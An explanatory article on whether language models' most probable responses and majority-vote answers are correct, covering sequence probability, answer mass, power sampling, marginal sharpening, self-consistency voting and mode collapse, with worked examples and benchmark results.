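# Whether a language model's most probable answers are correct, and how mode collapse affects this

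## How a language model spreads probability over answers

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Given a question, it can produce many responses, some much more probable than others. Engineers often treat a higher probability as a sign that a response is correct. They pick the most probable response, or they run the same question many times and keep the most common answer. How well this works depends a good deal on which probability they use and how the developers trained the model.

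### From tokens to responses

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each step the model takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole. If x is the question and the response consists of the tokens s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, then

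p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × p(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, call this product the sequence probability. It applies to the exact text of a response, so moving a comma produces a different sequence with its own probability. Sequence probabilities shrink quickly with length. A derivation of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a sequence probability of about 1 in 10²³. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, and they often correct for length, because otherwise a long correct derivation would rank below a short wrong guess merely because it is longer.

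In basic training, developers adjust the model to give as much probability as possible to the text in a large corpus, whether or not that text is true. Aboulalaâ (2026) concludes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct". If probable answers tend to be correct, that must come from the text, in which true statements outnumber false ones on many subjects.

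The model supplies only probabilities, and a separate procedure turns them into text. Sampling picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as the token's probability. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, but this may not produce the most probable response. For example, one opening token might have probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, while another has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first opening and produces a response with probability 0.30, although the second opening leads to one with probability 0.36. Sampling also rarely produces the most probable response. If the top token has probability 0.45 at every step, sampling picks the top token ten times in a row in only about one of every 2,900 attempts.

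A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. At temperature T, the procedure raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and as T approaches zero sampling turns into greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature is one form of sharpening, meaning any change that moves probability from less likely to more likely outputs. (Power sampling, another form, applies the exponent to whole responses instead of single tokens, which in general gives a different distribution.)

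### Base models and post-trained models

Developers train a base model only to predict text. Further training on instructions, preferences or rewards turns it into a post-trained model, the kind the public normally uses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the openly released Olmo 3 models through these stages. Olmo 3's developers first trained the base model on about 6 trillion tokens of general text, then on some more text. For the reasoning version, they then used some 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, and about 200,000 pairs of responses for preference training. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, rewarding output that passed a check.

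The probability a base model assigns to a response estimates how often such a text would follow such a question in the training corpus. After post-training, a response can also be probable because it resembles what the trainers rewarded.

### An example with five answers

Suppose a question has one correct answer, A, and the model spreads its probability over nine possible responses as follows. (Real responses are far more numerous and individually far less probable.)

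| Final answer | Responses that end in it | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | four derivations, 0.10 each | 0.40 |
| B (wrong) | two responses, 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.30 |
| C (wrong) | one response | 0.10 |
| D (wrong) | one response | 0.10 |
| E (wrong) | one response | 0.10 |

The most probable single response, at 0.25, is wrong, although the most probable final answer, A, is correct and has a total probability of 0.40 across its four derivations. Greedy decoding could produce a right or wrong answer, depending on how the responses begin. If the four derivations of A share an opening that no other response uses, that opening has probability 0.40 and greedy decoding ends in A.

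Saying that a model puts "high density" on an answer is therefore ambiguous. It may refer to sequence probability, by which B's first response wins, or to answer mass, the summed probability of all responses that end in the same final answer. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) writes answer mass as a sum over reasoning traces z, m(a | x) = Σ p(z, a | x), and argues that it is the right quantity for reasoning problems because different derivations of one answer support each other and should not compete. Short answers raise the same issue. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The paper groups such strings by meaning and adds up their probabilities.

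The modal answer is the final answer with the largest answer mass, which is A in the example. Nobody can sum over all derivations of a real problem, so researchers draw a finite set of samples and count the final answers. The most frequent one is the majority answer, which estimates the modal answer. The agreement is the majority answer's share of the samples. In the example, a hundred samples would contain about forty As and thirty Bs, but with five samples B could easily be the majority answer. Samples at T = 0.5 come from a sharpened distribution, so their agreement is usually higher than the answer mass at T = 1.

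"Density" can also refer to how much probability lies in a region of similar meanings. *Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) scores a response by the probability of responses close to it in meaning, even if their answers differ slightly. If C and D in the example were slightly different versions of B, the neighbourhood of B would hold 0.50 and A's only 0.40, so the wrong answer would lead again. *Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026) reports a similar kind of density in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. Correct solutions lay in regions 2.8 times as dense, on average, as those of incorrect ones. Because this finding compares regions, it doesn't establish whether the single most probable solution is correct.

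### What counts as correct

Here, an answer is correct when it matches a reference answer chosen beforehand. For program code, a set of tests can serve as the reference. Only the final answer has to match, so one of the four derivations of A would still count even if it contained two mistakes that cancelled out.

Reference answers can be wrong or disputable. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) had an outside validator choose between a true and a false reference answer for each of 100 questions. The validator disagreed with them on 7, though they suspected that some of these were careless mistakes by the validator.

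Many requests have no reference answer. There is no correct short story, and a person asking for advice may have several good options. Survey simulation requires a range of answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) train models to reproduce the spread of answers that real respondents gave to opinion surveys. A model that always returned the most common opinion would fail at this task, even if most respondents held that opinion.

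### Three explanations of agreement

If fifteen samples all give the same answer, the obvious explanation is that the model has the information or skill the question needs, so nearly every derivation reaches the correct answer. In the example, A's probability would have risen from 0.40 to, say, 0.95 because the model no longer produced most of the faulty derivations that led to other answers.

Mode collapse, a loss of output variety caused by training, would produce the same fifteen samples. It leaves a model concentrated on fewer outputs than some stated reference distribution, such as that of its base model. Suppose post-training raises the probability of the leading answer from 0.40 to 0.95 without adding any information about the question. Samples then agree much more often, but the grounds for believing the answer have not changed. Skobelev and colleagues measure this narrowing by the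 chance that two independent samples match. For final answers in the example, that chance rises from 0.28 to about 0.90.

The remaining explanation is systematic error, in which a model consistently favours the same wrong answer to a question across samples. B might hold 0.95 because a misconception is common in the training text. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case, the self-consistent error, in which every sample gives the same wrong answer. An error meets the paper's criterion if the greedy response is wrong and fifteen samples all agree with it in meaning. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that more concentrated answers were more often correct, but 13.4% of the incorrect cases still showed strong concentration on a wrong answer, and nearly all of these were unanimous over 20 runs.

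More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model can collapse onto B, since collapse is about how narrow the distribution has become and systematic error is about which answer it has narrowed to. It is also hard to tell knowledge from collapse using a variety score alone, because a model's outputs also become less varied when it stops making mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measure variety both over all outputs and over only the correct ones.

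### How researchers measure the link

A correctness signal is any quantity one can compute without the reference answer and use to predict whether an answer is correct. Examples are sequence probability, agreement, and semantic entropy, which measures how widely samples spread over different meanings.

The most common metric for such a signal is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random correct answer has a higher signal value than a random wrong one. For example, if three correct answers have values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong answers have values of 0.6 and 0.3, the correct answer has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher values than correct ones.

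Rank correlation also depends only on order. It runs from +1, when two quantities rank the items identically, through 0 to −1, when they rank them in reverse. Zenn and Geiping also use a binned correlation. They sort responses by probability into ten groups and correlate the group averages with accuracy. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so the binned correlation can be near-perfect despite many individual mistakes.

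A model is calibrated if its modal answers are correct as often as their mass implies, so that among the questions where the modal answer has a mass of 0.70, that answer is correct 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of questions, not of a single one. It also differs from the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. A model that put 0.40 on every modal answer and was right 40% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but models after reinforcement-based instruction tuning often were not, nor were models that reasoned step by step before answering. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also attributes the poor calibration of instruction-tuned models to the post-training algorithm.

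For all these measures, it matters whether the responses being compared answer the same question (a within-question comparison) or different questions (an across-question comparison). Choosing an answer requires a within-question comparison. In an across-question comparison, a measure can do well just by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

### The recurring test sets

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition math problems. The model puts its final answer in a box, and in Arzhantsev and colleagues' set-up, a program checks symbolically whether it equals the reference answer, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same.

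The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder. According to the Mathematical Association of America, it has 15 questions to be answered in three hours, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The 2025 test set for AI models has 30 problems.

GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. In Inspect's *GPQA* set-up, the model replies with one letter from A to D. Agreement between answers is weaker evidence of correctness here than on AIME, because two independent random guesses that are both wrong match one time in three on GPQA-Diamond and about one time in a thousand on AIME. The best models now answer nearly all the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, against 65% for human experts with doctorates, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists the benchmark as archived because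 scores have saturated. Researchers still use GPQA to study small open models, such as those of up to 8 billion parameters that Zenn and Geiping tested.

TruthfulQA is an exception because Lin and colleagues designed it to break the link between probability and truth. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories from health to law, target "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely under the training text. They chose 437 of the questions by discarding candidates that GPT-3, a base model from 2020, consistently answered correctly. A weak link on TruthfulQA is therefore little evidence of how often the link fails on ordinary questions.

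On TruthfulQA, the model either writes a sentence or chooses among reference answers. In January 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version with two options, matched in length and format where possible so that a model could not succeed by spotting the odd one out. The matching was only partly successful. *Judging by the Cover* reports that a simple classifier using six surface features, including negation and word count, picks out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the question, compared with 50% by chance.

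## Whether likelier responses are more often correct

The usual reason for trusting a model's likeliest responses is the training text. Zenn and Geiping give the argument in their introduction: developers train models on mostly correct data, so one would expect correct responses to receive more probability than incorrect ones. They then call this intuition too simple. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

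1. The training text is mostly right about the question.
2. The model's probabilities match that text.
3. The right answer's probability isn't split among many wordings or derivations.
4. The decoding procedure finds the most probable response.

### The training text and the model's fit to it

Zenn and Geiping assume, without testing it, that the text is mostly correct. This would be hard to test because the assumption applies to each question separately. A corpus can be right on most subjects and still repeat a popular medical myth more often than its correction. TruthfulQA is designed to find such cases.

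The premise only requires the right answer to be more common than any single wrong answer. If 30% of the passages on a question are right and the rest are split among ten different errors at 7% each, the right answer is still the most common. But the corpus contains no passages with the answer to a new competition problem, so there the argument must rest on the individual steps. Most written algebra is valid, so a likely next step is usually valid. This is weaker support, because a thirty-step derivation whose steps are each right 98% of the time is entirely right only 55% of the time.

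In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and compared their outputs with human translations held out from the training data. Random samples from the models resembled the human translations reasonably well in length, word choice and word order. Beam search, which extends a handful of the most probable partial translations at each step, produced outputs that resembled them less and were usually too short. The models' distributions therefore matched the text fairly well overall, but their high-probability outputs were unrepresentative of it.

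The match is looser for single words. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models with people who filled in the next word of a sentence. The models' and people's rankings of the words correlated at 0.48, but the models consistently ranked people's more common choices too low. For post-trained models, the argument depends instead on the premise that post-training rewarded correct responses.

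### Competing wordings

A model's probabilities for all possible responses sum to one, so the more probability one phrasing of an answer gets, the less is left for the others. Holtzman and others named this surface form competition in 2021, with "computer" and "PC" as an example. For short answers, grouping the phrasings by meaning largely solves the problem. A long derivation has an enormous number of possible phrasings, and whole lines of reasoning also compete for probability, as the four derivations of A did in the earlier example.

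### What exact search found in translation

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested engineers' long-held assumption that a better search for the most probable translation would give better translations. They built a search that was guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Adding a token can only lower a sequence's probability, so the program could drop any partial translation that was already less probable than a complete one it had found. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and scored the results with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

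| Search method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Ordinary search methods gave usable translations because they failed to find the empty one. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) lists the ten most probable German translations of one English sentence, where the empty translation ranked first and the best one ranked tenth.

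Length explains much of this. A 25-token translation with a probability of 0.6 per token has a sequence probability of about 3 in a million, so an empty output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is far more probable. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the empty translation was the most probable one for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. For the 48% of sentences where it was feasible, they also made exact search return a translation as long as beam search's, and both methods scored 37.0. At equal length, the extra probability neither improved nor worsened the score.

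Eikema and Aziz conclude more generally that the single most probable translation is "essentially arbitrary" because it holds so little of the probability. Even a thousand samples per sentence covered, on average, only between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability, depending on the language pair. They recommend minimum Bayes risk, which in its sampling form picks the candidate most similar on average to the model's other samples and is closely related to taking the majority answer. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also argues against judging a model by its most probable output, but examines what makes particular outputs of this kind bad, which a small probability alone doesn't explain.

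These were small systems trained only to translate, so their rate of empty outputs is weak evidence about current models. But the bias towards short outputs affects any ranking by sequence probability.

### The power distribution

Searching for the single most probable response is the extreme case. A milder way to favour probable responses is the power distribution, which raises the sequence probability of every response to an exponent α above 1 and rescales the results to sum to one:

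p_α(s | x) = p(s | x)^α / Σ p(s′ | x)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible responses s′. At α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As α grows without limit, only the most probable response remains.

Low temperature, with T = 1/α, applies the same exponent to each token separately, without accounting for what can follow it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, illustrate the difference with three two-token responses, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*, which have weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25. (The weights add up to 0.90, but only their ratios matter.) Plain sampling picks *a* first 44% of the time. Low temperature at T = 1/2 squares the first-token totals, 0.40 for *a* and 0.50 for *b*, and so picks *a* first 39% of the time. The power distribution at α = 2 squares each response's weight before adding, which gives 0.160 for *a* and 0.125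 for *b*, so *a* comes first 56% of the time. The power distribution therefore favours openings that lead to a few very probable responses over openings that lead to many moderately probable ones. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a different paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that the low-temperature and power distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for two-token responses.

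An identity determines what sharpening does to any feature f of a response, such as its length, or its correctness (1 if correct, 0 if not). Zenn and Geiping state it as

d/dα E[f(s)] = Cov(f(s), log p(s | x)),

with both the average and the covariance taken under the power distribution at the current α. A small increase in α changes each response's share in proportion to how far its log-probability lies above or below the average. Sharpening therefore raises a feature only as long as that feature covaries positively with log-probability.

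In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this to correctness. If P is the chance that a sampled response is correct, the right-hand side becomes P(1 − P)δ, where δ is the average log-probability of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones. Sharpening therefore raises P when δ is positive and lowers it when δ is negative. Zhou and colleagues assume that, among responses to the same question, more probable ones tend to be correct more often. If so, δ should usually be positive.

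### The strongest case for the link

Nobody can compute the sum over all responses, so Karan and Du sample from the power distribution approximately. Their program generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then chooses randomly between the new version and the old one, favouring the more probable text. After ten attempts, it adds another block. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and uses no training, reference answers or checking program.

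They compared it with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, applied to the same models using math problems with known answers. HumanEval, one of the tests, has 164 Python programming problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single response.

| Model | Test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
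| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling provides the best evidence that a model's own probabilities tend to favor correct responses. Using only those probabilities, it came within four points of reinforcement learning on math for both Qwen models and beat it on code for all three models. Its lead of almost 60 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5 partly reflects a drop in that model's score after reinforcement learning. Low temperature also accounts for much of the improvement, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH-500 with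 Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, say that sharpening works well when a correct response is more probable than any single wrong one but less probable than all the wrong ones combined. Suppose the correct response has probability 0.30 and seven wrong responses have 0.10 each. Plain sampling is then right 30% of the time, and the power distribution at α = 4 is right 92% of the time. In their test on 250 MATH-500 problems, a power sampler with sixteen candidates raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 66.8% to 79.2%.

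Later samplers have made the method much faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) looks ahead by trying out continuations, and reports a tenfold reduction in latency without loss of the reasoning gains. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops several candidates in parallel and reweights them as they grow. It reports running up to 17.6 times as fast as Karan and Du's type of sampler, with equal or better accuracy.

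### When sharpening picks the wrong answer

In the example with five answers, α = 4 gives a bad result because B's leading response, with probability 0.25, gets 39 times the weight of each of A's four derivations, which have probability 0.10 each.

| Final answer | Original share | Exponent 4 on sequences | Exponent 4 on answer mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 40% | 9% | 75% |
| B (wrong) | 30% | 85% | 24% |
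| C, D and E (wrong) | 10% each | 2% each | 0.3% each |

A was the most common answer before sharpening, but afterwards samples would agree on B far more often than they had agreed on A. The identity predicts this direction. The average log-probability is −2.30 for the correct responses and −1.98 for the incorrect ones, so δ is negative and A's probability starts to fall as soon as α rises above 1. A more accurate sampler would only reproduce the 85% more closely. Sharpening favors a few very probable responses, which Karan and Du regard as valuable for reasoning, but here that reduces A's share because A's probability is spread over many responses.

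Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, use almost the same example, with three correct derivations and a more probable wrong one, and report that sharpening can do this kind of damage in practice. With three models on three benchmarks, they compared votes among eight responses from plain sampling with votes among eight from power sampling at α = 4. Power sampling lowered the accuracy of the vote in seven of the nine cases, by up to 18.5 points. In the setting they examine most closely, sharpening made a single response more likely to be correct, but the right answer's lead shrank because the strongest wrong answer gained even more probability.

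### Sharpening the answer mass

The last column of the table applies the exponent after adding up the derivations of each answer. A then enters the calculation with 0.40 and B with 0.30, and sharpening widens A's lead. Arzhantsev and colleagues call this marginal sharpening and define it as

p(a | x) = m(a | x)^α / Σ m(a′ | x)^α,

where m is the answer mass. As α grows, the distribution closes in on the modal answer.

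When α is a whole number K, the program can avoid computing m directly, because m(a | x)^K equals the average product of answer a's probabilities under K independently sampled reasoning traces. The program therefore writes several traces (32 in the main experiments) and then a single answer, choosing tokens that are probable under several traces at once. This is an approximation because it ignores how a token affects the rest of the answer.

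On MATH-500, the method brought the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to about 91%, against 80.6% for plain sampling and 92.0% for a majority vote among 32 responses. Power sampling reached only 76.2%. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it also scored below plain sampling, at 69.4% against 70.9% (the paper's full results give 64.8%). The length limit may have contributed to these results. Plain sampling with the larger model solved only 29.2% of the problems within 2,048 tokens but 70.9% within 8,192, so unfinished reasoning clearly lowers scores a lot on this test.

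The methods rank differently on code. On HumanEval+, which adds stricter tests to HumanEval, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 84.3% with plain sampling, 89.0% with power sampling and about 92% with marginal sharpening. Voting is less useful for code because two correct programs rarely have the same text. The formula for m has the same weakness, because it adds up only traces that end in an identical answer string. Even so, writing one answer supported by many traces seems to work well.

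### Four comparisons

Zenn and Geiping measured how sequence probability relates to correctness in 14 models (given as 12 in a summary in the same paper). They used base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 in four sizes, Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Olmo 3. The six test sets were MATH-500, GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA (medical exam questions), three subjects from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions.

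Two of their eight decoding methods are the faster power samplers. Two more, beam search and best-of-N, look for the most probable response. Best-of-N does this by drawing N responses and keeping the most probable one. The other four change how each token is chosen. One lowers the temperature, and three exclude improbable tokens in different ways. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, and Qwen3's long "thinking" mode was off in the main experiments, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length.

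**Across questions.** For a given model, method and test set, more probable responses were often more likely to be correct. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the binned correlation between probability and correctness was nearly perfect on MATH-500, smaller but positive on four other test sets, and negative on IFEval. The decoding method hardly affected the correlation. Post-trained models had mostly positive correlations, while those of base models varied more and were often strongly negative on IFEval. Across all combinations of test set, method and model, the correlation tended to be higher where accuracy was higher, with a coefficient of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones.

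**Across settings of one method.** Changing a method's setting, such as the number of candidates in best-of-N, could almost always make its responses more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling, even when Zenn and Geiping picked each method's best setting after seeing the results. Power samplers found more probable responses, but these were not always more accurate. Beam search often did worse, but this is weak evidence about high-probability responses, because the software corrected for length and returned long responses with low sequence probability.

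Among 32 responses to the same question, sampled at T = 0.25, the correlations between probability and correctness were spread evenly around zero, so a more probable response was about as likely to be worse as better. The average correlation was positive only on MATH-500. Giving more probable responses a larger vote often reduced accuracy compared with giving every response an equal vote.

The within-question correlation tended to be higher for questions that the model answered correctly more often, though with a lot of scatter. This makes sense if sequence probability measures how typical a response is for the model. An unusual response is more likely to contain a mistake when the typical response is correct, but if the typical response is wrong, only an unusual one can be correct.

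According to the abstract on Zenn and Geiping's conference page, methods based on the power distribution often produce responses that are both more likely and more correct than those of low-temperature sampling. The full text of June 2026 is less favorable to power sampling, and it is the better guide because it breaks the results down by model and test set. In it, a vote among power samples mostly improved on an ordinary vote on MATH-500, but was worse on GPQA and MMLU.

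### How difficulty creates a correlation

Probability can correlate strongly with correctness across questions even if it doesn't predict correctness within any single question. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90 times out of 100 and a hard one 20 times out of 100. The easy question has a short, routine solution, so every response to it is more probable than any response to the hard one. If probability is unrelated to correctness within each question, the AUROC for each is 0.5. Pooling the 200 responses raises the AUROC to 0.85, because most of the correct responses are to the easy question and most of the wrong ones are to the hard question.

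Length seems to explain little of the correlation across questions. Hard problems tend to need longer solutions, but when Zenn and Geiping used the average log-probability per token instead of the total, the rank correlations barely changed. The correlation could reflect how certain the model is at each step, which also varies with difficulty. Sequence probability can therefore help someone decide which questions to pass on to a human expert, because that decision requires a signal of difficulty.

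### Reconciling the two results

Karan and Du's gains may seem to conflict with within-question correlations centred on zero. By the covariance identity, raising α from 1 to 4 can make exact power sampling more accurate only if, for at least part of that range, the more probable responses to the same question are more often correct.

The results are compatible if mild sharpening gives most of the benefit. Sampling at T = 1 sometimes picks an odd token and the response goes wrong from there, which leaves it with very low probability. Even mild sharpening makes such responses rare. Zenn and Geiping measured their correlations at T = 0.25, where most of these responses would already be gone. Karan and Du's results fit this explanation. On MATH-500, low temperature alone gave more than half of the improvement for each model, and accuracy stayed fairly stable for α above 2.

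The best exponent also differs between questions. Xiao and colleagues tried five values of α from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH-500 problems. Of the five problems they show in detail, one did best only at 16, another was already solved every time at 2, and the other three did best in between. Across all 20 problems, the best single exponent was α = 2, which fell short of each problem's best result by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with 17 at α = 4. The best exponent varies partly because a fixed exponent changes some distributions much more than others. Yang and colleagues show that, for α slightly above 1, the size of the change is proportional to the variance of the log-probabilities, which differs from question to question.

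Xiao and colleagues therefore adjust the exponent α for each question. Whether to raise or lower it depends on δ, which can't be calculated without knowing which responses are correct. Their method instead checks whether the more probable responses are also those whose final answers agree with the other samples, and raises α if they are. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method reached 81.4% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 74.8% at a fixed exponent of 4. However, the method ends with a majority vote, so the gain can't all be attributed to the better exponent.

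## Why the most common answer is often taken to be correct

A majority vote requires less of a model than a search for its most probable response does. In the example with five answers, the most probable response is wrong, but a vote over enough samples returns A, which has the largest answer mass. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method and named it self-consistency. The paper's argument for the method is still the usual reason for treating agreement as a sign of correctness.

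### The argument behind self-consistency

Wang and colleagues had models write out their reasoning, drew 40 responses to each question, and counted the final answers. They expected the most common answer to be correct because there are usually several valid ways to reach the one correct answer to a hard problem. Faulty reasoning can go wrong at many points, so wrong answers should scatter. If the samples are independent and the errors do scatter, the most common answer will be correct.

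In one of their examples, a cyclist makes two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between them. Greedy decoding gave 40 miles, because the model subtracted the 20 but not the 15. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer of 25 miles. One subtracted both numbers from 60, and the other calculated that the second stop was at mile 45 and then subtracted 20.

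On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. A version of GPT-3 went from 60.1% to 78.0%. The much weaker UL2 model improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each PaLM vote by the probability of the response. When they corrected the probabilities for length, the weighted vote scored 74.1%, almost the same as the plain count, because the corrected probabilities were nearly equal. Without the correction, it scored 59.9%. The improvement therefore came entirely from counting answers.

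### The condition for a correct vote

As the number of independent samples grows, each answer's share of them approaches its answer mass. The majority answer therefore settles on the modal answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) states the consequence for a single question: with unlimited samples, the vote is correct if and only if the correct answer is the most probable one. In symbols, with a* as the correct answer, the condition is

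m(a* | x) > m(a | x) for every wrong answer a.

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the chance that the vote returns the correct answer falls to zero as the number of samples grows.

The correct answer can be the most common one with less than half of the probability. In the earlier example it has 0.40, and even 0.20 would be enough if eighty wrong answers had 0.01 each. The share it needs depends on how many wrong answers there are and how evenly the errors are spread over them. With two options, it needs more than 50%. With the four options of GPQA-Diamond, 26% is enough if the errors are spread evenly, but 49% is too little if a single wrong answer has the other 51%. On AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, a fraction of one percent could be enough in principle, though real errors are never spread so evenly.

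The argument therefore depends on errors scattering, which they don't always do. A tempting mistake, such as forgetting the second stop, leads many derivations to the same wrong number. Multiple-choice questions make this worse because they offer only a few wrong answers, which their writers chose to be plausible.

The number of samples needed depends on the margin γ, the modal answer's mass minus that of the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that a vote among K samples returns the modal answer with probability at least

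1 − (|A| − 1) × exp(−Kγ²/2),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. For the example, γ is 0.10 and |A| is 5, so about 1,200 samples guarantee that A wins 99% of the time. The bound is cautious, and a normal approximation puts the real requirement at roughly 370. That is still far more than most people draw. Because the margin enters as a square, halving it quadruples the number of samples.

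### What more votes do

The simplest case has one correct and one wrong answer. If each sample is correct with probability 0.6, a vote among five is correct when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

Five votes thus raise accuracy from 60% to 68%. If each sample is correct with probability 0.4, five votes instead lower accuracy from 40% to 32%. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result for human juries in 1785. The table extends the calculation to larger numbers of votes and includes a pair of questions, one answered correctly 85% of the time and the other 45%.

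| Votes | 60% question | 40% question | 85% question | 45% question | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 97% | 41% | 69% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 100% | 31% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 100% | 16% | 58% |

Sampling more answers and taking the most common one makes the result more likely to be the model's most probable answer. When that answer is wrong, a small sample can still give a correct result by chance, but adding samples makes this less likely.

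A benchmark average can hide how voting affects individual questions. The average for the 60% and 40% questions stays at exactly 50% regardless of the number of votes, even though accuracy steadily rises on the first and falls on the second. For the other pair, the average rises at first because accuracy on the easy question improves quickly, then falls as accuracy on the hard question slowly declines. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports this kind of rise and fall in real systems and attributes it to the same mix of easy and hard questions.

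According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), as the number of votes grows, accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is correct. Accuracy can start above that share and fall towards it, as it does for the last pair in the table, where it falls towards 50%. Bay and Yearick find that the results of voting settle within a few dozen samples, while the share of questions with at least one correct sample keeps rising. A program that could recognise correct answers, such as a reliable set of tests for code, could use those rare correct samples, which a vote discards.

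### What independence does and doesn't provide

Samples from separate runs are independent in the narrow sense that, once the model and the question are fixed, one sample does not influence the next. Bay and Yearick measured the remaining dependence between attempts at the same problem and found it near zero, so this premise of the argument usually holds.

Condorcet's jurors may have learned different things, but a model's samples all come from one distribution. If a misconception is the most probable answer in that distribution, every sample is more likely to repeat it than to give any other answer. Drawing a thousand samples instead of ten shows more precisely which answer the model favours, but adds no outside evidence about the question.

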